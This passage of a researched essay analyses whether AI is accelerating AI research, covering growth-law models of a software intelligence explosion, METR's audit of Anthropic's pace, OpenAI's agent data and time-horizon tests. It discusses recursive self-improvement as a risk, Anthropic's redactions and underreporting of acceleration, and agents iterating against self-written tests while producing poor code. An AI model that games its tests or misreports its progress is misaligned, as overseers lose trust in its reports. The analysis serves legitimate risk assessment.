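
A more consequential reply is that researchers need chips only to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips. Both inputs to research then grow during the speed-up, so it is wrong to treat K as fixed in the formula.

A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those near the size of the largest training runs, and that the number of these doesn't grow. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world had enough compute to run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet progress didn't slow. But the compute available for smaller experiments grew enormously over the same period. That growth may have made up for the decline in large experiments, and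 it would end if the supply of chips stopped growing.

This disputed assumption changes the worked example more than any other. Suppose research input in the growth law comes from the constant-elasticity formula with a ρ of −0.2, instead of from labor alone. Thirty times the labor then gives 4.1 times the input, and with a λ of 0.6 the pace rises only 2.3-fold.

| Version of the example | Starting pace, in OOMs a year | First OOM takes | Three OOMs take |
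|---|---|---|---|
| Research needs only labor | 7.7 | 2 months | 10 months |
| Research needs experiments, which get cheaper in step with software | 2.3 | 6.5 months | 2.8 years |
| Research needs experiments, which don't get cheaper | 2.3 | 11 months | 27 years |

In the last version, automation makes progress barely faster than the old pace for a year, and then progress nearly stops. The 27-year figure is unrealistic because it assumes that nobody buys more chips. But the table shows that a shortage of experiments could prevent fast progress as well as a software-only singularity.

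Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, so the bottleneck would matter little early on but a lot after a few orders of magnitude. He gives a 10–40% chance that software gains alone could raise effective compute by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year.

Progress could still start fast with Erdil and Barnett's ρ of −0.4. If algorithms had been improving 3× a year and AI supplied 30 times the labor, the formula implies progress 3.2 times as fast, or about 34× a year, before diminishing returns. If Erdil and Barnett are right that the gains end within one order of magnitude, the speed-up would last well under a year.

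### Greenblatt's estimate and its correction

In the LessWrong thread, Ryan Greenblatt worked out whether the loop would sustain itself, using his early-2025 figures for annual growth: 3–4× for algorithms, 4× for hardware and 2× for labor. Because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, he treated the doubled labor as equivalent to the same people working 2^0.7, or about 1.6, times as fast. He guessed that a tenth of the compute would make researchers 2.5 times slower. This gave compute an exponent of 0.4, since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, and left 0.6 for labor.

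Greenblatt first calculated that doubling labor would raise algorithmic progress 2.3-fold, enough for a self-sustaining loop. Another participant pointed out that the derivation was wrong. Greenblatt had divided one year's growth in algorithms by one year's growth in inputs, and that ratio changes if one uses months or decades instead of years. The correct calculation compares growth rates, which means taking logarithms:

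growth of research input = 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6 = 0.84

returns to all inputs = ln 3.5 / 0.84 = 1.5

returns to labor alone = 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9

The last step is necessary because only labor grows in a software-only singularity. The result is just under 1, and it would be 0.99 if progress were 4× a year instead of 3.5×. Greenblatt accepted the correction.

Greenblatt also had to estimate how much extra labor a company gets from better algorithms. The calculation above assumes that doubling training efficiency doubles the labor the company's chips can supply. After reading a comment by Davidson, he thought a fourfold increase was more likely, because better training also makes each AI researcher more capable. That would raise the result from 0.9 to 1.8, changing it much more than the correction did.

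If 0.9 is right, the loop narrowly fails to sustain itself. The pace would fall by about 14% with each OOM gained, assuming no duplication beyond what Greenblatt had already allowed for. If automation had the same effect as making every researcher work thirty times as fast, progress would start at about 4.2 OOMs a year and total about 3.2 OOMs in the first year. Over a year or two, this would be hard to distinguish from a slow singularity.

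### Fast progress now makes a loop more likely

Because r is the growth of software divided by the growth of research input, faster past progress implies a higher r. Someone who thinks that algorithms already improve 10× a year but that no self-sustaining loop is possible must explain why so little extra research produced so much progress. With Greenblatt's inputs, progress of 10× a year gives a return to labor of about 1.65.

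One explanation is that past progress came mostly from experiments. For the return to labor to be below 1, compute would need a weight of at least 0.57 instead of 0.4. Labor would then matter less, so automation would produce a smaller jump. With a compute weight of 0.57, thirty times as much labor would speed up progress 4.3-fold instead of 7.7-fold. Another possible explanation is that some improvements depend on scale, which would inflate the historical rate of progress and therefore the estimate of r. Either explanation for the lack of a self-sustaining loop also implies a smaller speed-up.

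Tadepalli's simulations show the same connection. Better AI can help research by doing a larger share of the tasks, which he calls capability, and by doing more work per unit of compute on the tasks it already does, which he calls efficiency. Neither is enough without the other. If AI becomes very efficient but can't do every task, the remaining human work delays the rest. If it can do nearly every task but doesn't become more efficient, the company has to spread a fixed amount of AI labor across more tasks.

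Efficiency grew by about 0.92 log units a year and research staff by 0.86, so the returns to efficiency are 1.07. Tadepalli measured capability by the length of tasks that AI can complete. He estimated that each doubling of that length lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people, which gives returns of 3.45. Both returns must exceed 1 for the loop to sustain itself.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. The loop sustained itself in 49% of them. In another 37%, only efficiency fell short. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because the ranges were chosen to cover noisy and conflicting evidence. The more robust result is that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, since its returns were lower than capability's in 80% of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress is also the largest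 source of uncertainty about whether the loop sustains itself, accounting for 45% of it, while the other five inputs together account for 24%.

None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress had a self-sustaining loop, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Rapid progress without a loop is therefore possible in this model but uncommon, occurring in 15% of the fastest fifth. That share is probably too low, because the model leaves out experiment compute. If experiments matter, research input includes chips, whose numbers grew faster than staff, and labor accounts for only part of past progress. Both corrections would lower the estimated returns.

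When the feedback loop doesn't sustain itself in Tadepalli's model, growth slows gradually. If the lower of the two returns is 0.75, the growth rate eventually falls by 16% each time cumulative research doubles. At 0.44, the bottom of his 95% interval, it falls by 32%. The model doesn't give the size of the initial jump in speed, because it assumes people always do some of the research.

### Forethought's simulations

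Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates the jump. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much labor with no increase in compute.

Davidson and Houlden assume a Cobb–Douglas form, so experiments slow research down without imposing a ceiling. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up software progress only 2.8-fold, because they duplicate some of each other's work. Having them think 30 times as fast speeds it up another 5.5-fold, for a total of about 15×. Surveys of AI researchers implied figures from 10× to 28×. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious range of 2× to 32×, with a median of 8×, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made some easy discoveries.

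Their median r is 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They started from an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, doubled it because better training makes AI smarter as well as cheaper, and raised it to 4 to account for post-training. They then lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would not grow, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger machines to design for, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen as a field matures. Each step is reasonable, but several are guesses large enough to move the result across the dividing line.

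Davidson and Houlden also cap software improvement at 6 to 16 OOMs beyond the first system that can do all AI research. Much of that range comes from guesses about how inefficiently the human brain learns.

The simulations gave about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. These are years of overall progress at the recent rate. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to growth in compute. The simulations hold compute fixed, so three years of overall progress in one year requires six years of software progress.

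The chance that progress accelerates after the jump is also about 60%, but either outcome can occur without the other. Some runs accelerate but start from such a small jump that they don't reach three years' worth of progress in time, while others reach it as they slow down. The formula for successive doublings shows how much progress a loop can produce even if it doesn't sustain itself. At the recent rate, software as the paper defines it doubles every three months, and with the median jump it starts doubling every 11 days.

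| r after the median 8× jump | Software doublings in the first year | Years of overall progress | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 13 | 1.6 | About 80× |
| 0.9 | 24 | 3 | About 4,000× |

These figures use Davidson and Houlden's median allowance for duplication and ignore the limits on software, and including those limits would lower the figures somewhat. The last column uses their assumption that software doubles twice for every doubling of training efficiency. They estimate that recent algorithmic progress, measured by training efficiency, has been about 4× a year. Even with an r of 0.6, the year after automation would bring roughly three years' worth of algorithmic progress at that rate.

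The sudden jump is the least realistic part of the model, since AI is likely to take over research gradually. In another version, the boost builds up over five years. The chance of three years' progress in one year was 59%, about the same as before, and the chance of ten years' progress in one rose to 32%. Davidson and Houlden gave this version a higher r and more distant limits because it starts earlier, when more discoveries remain, and this probably explains the rise. With a gradual build-up, part of the speed-up comes before AI can do all AI research, so algorithms could be improving unusually fast before AGI arrives.

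### A weak loop with growing inputs

All these calculations hold chips fixed after automation to test whether software progress could keep accelerating by itself. Before AGI, companies will keep hiring and buying chips, so a feedback loop that can't sustain itself can still raise the rate of progress for as long as these inputs keep growing.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the strength of the loop as the product of three numbers. The first is the returns to research, which Cunningham, Whitfill and their colleagues put at about 1, because algorithms and research input had both been growing roughly threefold a year. The second is how much research productivity rises with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The third is how many points AI gains per unit of logarithmic growth in algorithmic efficiency, which is about 6.5. The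 loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1, which requires each point to make research about 15% more productive.

They estimate the actual figure at no more than about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was uncertain and perhaps zero. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold labor uplift, which works out to 9% a point over those 16 points. This is probably an overestimate, because people tend to exaggerate how much AI helps them and labor is only one input to research.

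A gain of 9% a point gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. Each gain in algorithms leads to a further gain 0.56 times as large, which leads to another, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the original gain. If outside inputs alone would keep algorithms improving 3× a year, the loop would eventually raise the rate to 3^2.3, or about 12× a year, without sustaining itself. If the true labor uplift is only twofold, the loop's strength is 0.28 and the rate rises to about 4.6× a year.

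Progress would take some years to reach these rates and would stay there only while staff and experiment compute kept growing about threefold a year. A chip shortage would lower the rates directly. The rates also exclude the effect of growth in training compute, which makes AI a better researcher even when algorithms do not improve. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been rising, so the loop may already be stronger than its average since early 2025.

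Progress could also come in "growth spurts". Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute use to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Gains from making fuller use of a chip's capacity must also run out. AI may be best at problems like these, where a computer can check the answer with little compute. An early acceleration in such work would then be a poor guide to the pace a year later, unless AI went on to improve the other parts of training.

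A spurt could also be narrow. AI might become extremely good at the kinds of optimisation that speed up its own training, while its usefulness for other work grows much more slowly because it lacks data on that work. Measured algorithmic efficiency could then rise very fast without AGI being close.

In a July 2026 note for METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, Whitfill and Cunningham describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They list shortages of data, training compute, AI labor and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might not last, but they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how much the discovery of better algorithms speeds up as AI becomes more capable, and AI companies are best placed to measure this.

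## Measurements inside AI companies

The datasets on released models end too early to show much of AI's effect on AI research. AI companies have newer data. In November 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal records, and OpenAI reported data on its own researchers.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had what it called unprecedented access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the company's use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had declined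 a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

METR had scores for unreleased models but did not run the models itself. It also knew when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes this as one of the most useful facts in the assessment. A graph of public releases leaves out models that Anthropic used only internally, and those models may have been helping its researchers for months.

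The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Analysts give each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, chosen so that the difference between them predicts the model's score on that benchmark. This puts models on the same scale even if they were run on different benchmarks. The index rises roughly linearly while effective compute grows exponentially, so "twice as fast" means that the index has twice the slope and effective compute grows by twice as many orders of magnitude a year. For example, if a company's effective compute had been growing 10× a year, at twice that pace it would grow 100× a year.

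### Twice the slope, with wide margins

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well-specified if a program or a language model can grade it. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's estimate that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

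| METR's estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2×; 1.3× or 3× would not have surprised the team |
| Main fit to the index | 1.9×, with a 95% interval from 1.5× to 2.8× |
| Same data, other analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |

The 95% interval understates the overall uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR changed its assumption about the distribution of task difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, so few unsolved tasks remain to distinguish the newest models.

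METR has two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's figures may understate its earlier progress, in which case the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the wider comparison misleading. By contrast, *Over eight months of progress in two*, an earlier analysis of one Anthropic model, suggested that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores relative to Epoch AI's independent ones.

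### A jump, or a late start

The model in that analysis is Mythos Preview, which scored far above Anthropic's previous models. According to leaked information, it belongs to a new tier, larger than the company's Opus models. A bigger model could produce a one-time jump in the index without any lasting change in the pace of progress.

In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview. The slope after the jump was still 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the new line started ten weeks later to give researchers time to use the model. METR also found that its newest data points, from unreleased models, made a lasting change more plausible than a jump alone. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently.

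METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It had Anthropic's own data on the compute used in each kind of training, which outsiders have to guess at. That should settle the question for the overall trend, but it may not for Mythos Preview. As dprkay points out, that model could have been on the compute trend while the Opus models after it were well below it.

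nostalgebraist raised a more serious challenge after METR's assessment came out, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running LessWrong thread. The industry's best scores on the Epoch index started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. That acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. If reasoning and automation had each doubled the industry's pace, its best scores would now be rising four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may simply be the gain from large-scale reasoning training, arriving later than it did at OpenAI.

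Other data make this plausible. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three of four measures, and reasoning models seemed to have caused it. Still, Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the delay would have to come from the time it took to scale up the training. METR saw relevant internal data on reinforcement learning, but the public can't check what they show.

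If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's doubling comes from a discovery that opened up easy gains, and is weak evidence about automation.

### AI's share, and the missing evidence

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts forward in response to METR's figures, which their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) takes to mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. That matches 2^0.8, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale.

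Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder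 to check.

The loss of the algorithmic estimates matters most for judging how fast algorithms are improving, because people outside the companies have to infer that rate from benchmark scores. Publishing the estimates might not have settled the question, however, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. The check would have been useful because moving chips from safety to capabilities work could speed up progress without any help from AI.

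### Anthropic's reports on itself

METR had already criticized Anthropic's account of its own acceleration. In May 2026, METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. METR accepted that conclusion, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

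Anthropic based part of its case on a staff survey. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse and badly framed. The company had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked a possible large acceleration before full automation. Much of the remaining evidence was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

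In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that the speed-up from AI was significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but that Anthropic still thought a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. Chan and Huamani quote METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

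The August report also shows how the index can miss abilities that matter for research. An unreleased model called Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the AECI. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* equates that gap to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic had not given Model 2 the usual range of general skills, because it built the model for internal use.

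The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 uses it in the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold has two conditions. Overall progress in capabilities must be, or look set to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must plausibly be due to AI rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has.

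How much progress has sped up depends on the baseline. METR compared the past year with Anthropic's average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but warns that this period may have been unusually slow, so twice that average could be less than twice the fastest sustained rate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

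### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the company's researchers far more than twofold.

Training compute and algorithms both contribute to capability, and training compute is still growing at its old rate. Suppose each used to supply one OOM a year. For the total to double from two OOMs a year to four, algorithms must now supply three, so they must improve three times as fast as before. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the old growth, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2–3× to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

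This step also turns METR's ratios into yearly rates of algorithmic progress. The table starts from Greenblatt's early-2025 figures, in which training compute grew 4× a year and algorithms improved 3.5× a year. It keeps compute growth at 4× a year.

| Overall pace compared with before | Algorithmic progress per year |
|---|---|
| 1× | 3.5× |
| 1.1× | 4.6× |
| 1.4× | 10× |
| 1.9× | 38× |
| 2.9× | 530× |

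The central estimate of 1.9 implies extremely fast algorithmic progress by almost anyone's standard, while the ratio of 1.4 implies only the rate that the Epoch AI essay considers normal. A rough cross-check gives a lower central figure. dprkay reads METR's new trend as 29 points a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the gain at about 6.5 points for each unit of logarithmic growth in algorithmic efficiency. If the two indexes use the same scale, effective compute is growing about 87× a year, and algorithms are improving about 22×. Both calculations also assume that gains on gradable tasks are worth as much compute as equal gains in general ability, which probably overstates the recent models' progress.

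The second step converts the speed-up in algorithmic progress into a labor uplift. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas formula that gives labor and experiment compute equal weight, so the labor uplift is the square of the speed-up, or 4–9×. Other assumptions about how the two inputs combine give different answers.

| Assumption | Labor uplift for 2× faster algorithmic progress | For 3× |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb–Douglas, equal weights (Cotra) | 4× | 9× |
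| Cobb–Douglas, labor weight of 0.6 (Greenblatt) | 3.2× | 6.2× |
| Equal weights, ρ = −0.2 | 4.5× | 12× |
| Equal weights, ρ = −0.4 | 5.2× | 22× |

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the necessary uplift is about 10×, though it could be substantially more or less. A 10× uplift is as if every researcher had ten days for each day that passes outside the company, which is worth much more than a team ten times the size.

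Cotra's allowance for this last step may be too small. With Greenblatt's inputs and the growth law, keeping the overall pace doubled would require a labor uplift of about 14× after three months and over 100× after a year. Nobody reports an uplift near 100×. So either AI's contribution became large only in the last few months, as METR and dprkay suspect, or the true acceleration is well below 2×, or ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than Greenblatt's inputs imply.

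### What the staff report

Anthropic's staff answered informal Slack polls with emoji reactions. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. Cotra finds this fits the inferred 10× surprisingly well. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Two uncertain figures can easily agree by chance. A uniform error in Cotra's first step grows in the second, because the formula squares it. If overall progress became 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, and algorithms had supplied half of it before the speedup, algorithms would be improving 1.8 times as fast and the initial labor uplift would be only about 3.2×.

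Self-reports have also risen quickly. For an earlier model, *wunan's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, gives a median of 2× and a mean of over 3× among heavy users. A commenter there doubted even those figures, because people in an earlier METR experiment had overestimated how much AI helped them. Staff may also be thinking of the tasks they use AI for most. Someone who writes code twelve times as fast but spends the rest of the day in meetings or waiting for results isn't twelve times as productive.

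Counts of code are less subjective. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a July note for METR, Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the gain in research from the gain in code. If each line was as good as before, every model Kwa tried gave an uplift of more than 2× from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagreed. As an illustration, if code had a weight of one third in a Cobb–Douglas formula for a researcher's output, eight times as much code would double that output.

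The code figures date from a few months before the polls and support an uplift of at least about two, if the quality of the code has not fallen. The models had improved by October, so an uplift of ten or more is possible by then, but the emoji polls are the only direct evidence for it.

### OpenAI's measurements

On 18 November OpenAI published its own study, *Research acceleration* (2026). It tracks how much researchers use AI agents, how that use compares with the cost of human labor, and how researchers spend their time. It measures output by lines of code changed, experiments run, and OpenAI's version of the Epoch index. The subtitle, "The jagged frontier", refers to how unevenly the agents perform.

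Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the work of running finished models efficiently. OpenAI concluded that "humans are still central to AI development".

These success rates are hard to reconcile with a tenfold uplift. If agents did 46% of a researcher's work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the researcher would work 1.9 times as fast. A tenfold uplift requires AI to cut the time the work takes by 90%. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's models and tasks differ from OpenAI's. An agent that fails can also leave a person with a useful draft, and cheap agents make it worth running experiments that people would previously have skipped. But the comparison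 suggests that the 12× figure from the Slack polls applies to the work that AI does well.

Agent use has grown very fast. According to Udinmwen, some researchers at OpenAI now use up to $23,000 worth of agent computing a day, a rate that would come to almost $6 million over 250 working days. According to figures from an earlier OpenAI study, cited by dprkay, a researcher at the 90th percentile used $7,500 worth a day in mid-August, double the amount about five weeks earlier. OpenAI's real cost may be much lower than these prices, perhaps a tenth by dprkay's assumption, but even then spending per researcher can double only a few more times before it becomes unaffordable.

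In September, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this counts running time, so an agent that spends all night on a useless experiment adds as much to the total as one that finds a better algorithm in the same time. The amount of code written and the number of experiments run don't measure discovery either. A capability index comes closer to measuring it, but can't separate AI's contribution from that of compute or hiring.

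*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the new data to criticize forecasts based on benchmarks. Naam compared the length of internal tasks that AI completes 80% of the time with the lengths predicted from capability scores and METR's task-based tests, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) recently updated. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal task length grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

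The gap in length alone doesn't show that progress is slow, because a measure can start lower and still rise at the same rate. The slower growth is more worrying for anyone who relies on the index, though four months is a short period. METR's finding covers well-specified tasks, and METR says the connection to messier work is uncertain. If ability at real research grows more slowly than the index, then the algorithmic progress that matters for AGI is slower than a rate of 38× a year suggests.

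### Has the speed-up begun to compound?

Cotra worries more that the speed-up will compound, in which case naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Chan and Huamani report that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute or data, slowing Anthropic's progress. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

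METR's main fit consists of two straight lines, with a steeper slope after October 2025. Either a one-time speed-up or the first year of a self-sustaining loop would produce that shape. To distinguish between them, METR would need to see the slope keep rising within the new period. dprkay guesses that it did, with the pace going from 1.5 to 2 times the old one during 2026, but this guess depends on a handful of models with large errors. nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line after the break.

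Even a steady slope would not rule out feedback, since the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the pace.

The staff polls are also inconclusive. In the model of Cunningham, Whitfill and their colleagues, a 12× uplift would be enough for a self-sustaining loop only if the AI providing it scored no more than about 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the index. Claude Opus 4.8 already scored 16 points above, and Anthropic's best internal model in October was presumably further ahead. So even a 12× uplift implies that, on average since early 2025, the loop has been too weak to sustain itself. It was strong enough more recently if the uplift rose from 4× to 12× while the index rose by less than about seven points, provided the staff reports are accurate, which METR doubts.

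METR's understanding is that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". The faster pace so far has therefore come from AI helping people, well before AGI and without full automation. Anthropic's data show that pace increasing once, but cover too short a time to show whether it will keep increasing.

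## Tests of AI systems on research tasks

In autumn 2026 Anthropic's staff said AI made them about twelve times as fast, while OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of its two- to four-hour research tasks unaided. Tests on fixed tasks measure more directly how much of AI research the systems could already do, though most use tasks whose results are easy to check.

### Measuring ability by the length of a task

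METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI system is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the system can run. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people.

METR had 228 tasks in the suite it released in January 2026, and METR (2026) counted 31 that take a person eight hours or longer. They come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

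P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᶜ)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the horizon, and c sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and c is 1, the system should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

METR times people who are new to each task, so an employee who already knew the code would finish sooner. An eight-hour horizon therefore corresponds to less than a day of an experienced researcher's work. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, since each comes with complete instructions and a clear test of success.

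### The November 2026 update

By May 2026 the best models had outgrown this suite, and METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks for METR's update of 20 November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

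The human baseline is less reliable than before because, as Faisal notes, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Measuring them would be expensive, since timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

METR also tested models on tasks that need judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

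A year earlier, METR had rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and it now rates Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Evidently a design can meet METR's bar even if its researchers would not use it. METR has too few of these tasks to estimate how fast models are improving, and its researcher Matt Putz expects trends in such work to stay hard to establish.

### How robust is the doubling time?

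The trend holds under most changes to the analysis. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on 29 November, allowed for errors in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

The horizons themselves changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such errors hardly affect the doubling time if they multiply every horizon by about the same amount, but an error that grows with task length would affect it. ErnestScribbler could not test for one likely cause of such an error, which is that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons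 have grown faster than METR estimates.

Progress in ability can also be uneven when the doubling time is steady. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the January suite without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them thirty. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Models that kept doubling their horizons at the same pace beyond 30 minutes must have been gaining ability faster than before.

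The data are little help in predicting where the trend goes next. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable curves to the January data about equally well, but the curves give very different forecasts.

### When a computer can check the work

AI does best when it can easily test its own work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt describes giving AI agents two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of labor. With an hour or two of written guidance and some reminders, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor.

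Greenblatt guessed that, in March 2026, public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That would be about twenty times their horizon on METR's suite, when he had expected about four times. His explanation is that an agent can write tests and then keep changing its program until more of them pass. The agent makes many bad decisions, but the tests expose most of them and it tries again.

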